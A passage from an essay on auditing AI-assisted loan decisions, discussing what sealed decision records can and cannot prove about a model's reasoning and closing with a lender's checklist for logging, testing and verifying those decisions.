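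The claim is reasonable for the ruling itself, because the software applies fixed rules. The recorded clauses produce the result, and an examiner can repeat the calculation. Some rulings also depend on earlier events in the session. The record's definition doesn't list that history as a field, so the examiner may need earlier records too.

The claim doesn't cover the model's decision to propose the action. For the loan, the record might show that the agent had authority to send refusals and that clause 12 allowed this one. Both would be true whether the ratio or the note had led the model to propose the refusal. Tallam explicitly leaves model behaviour outside the architecture, but a reader who sees only "full account" could easily miss this.

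A seal does not make any of these explanations true. Tallam's is true because the ruling follows from the clauses, as a scorecard's total follows from its points. An explanation of a language model's judgement has no such guarantee, so it needs support from tests. Legal checks don't provide that support. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) examines whether the explanations that public agencies send people satisfy the relevant statute, not whether they are faithful.

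### A design checklist

| When | What the lender does | What an examiner can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Moves every step that rules can settle into ordinary software | Recalculate those steps |
| | Withholds material that should not count, such as clerks' advice | Confirm from the stored input that the model never received it |
| | Secures access to the model version for as long as disputes can arise | Rerun the decision |
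| | Lodges the test plan and thresholds with an outside party | See whether the lender ran and reported every planned test |
| At each decision | Stores the exact input, model version and full reply, including rejected replies | Look for discarded approvals |
| | Labels each reason by kind, writer and time | Separate reasoning from later justification |
| | Seals the entry, and has a second writer record the same events | Find changes and omissions |
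| Every month and after each change | Reruns a sample of files with suspected influences removed | See how the model behaved at the time of the decision |
| When a test fails | Stops using the stated reasons in refusal notices and reviews the affected decisions | Trace which applicants received a doubtful reason |
| When the retention period ends | Deletes personal files but keeps the hashes | Verify the rest of the log |
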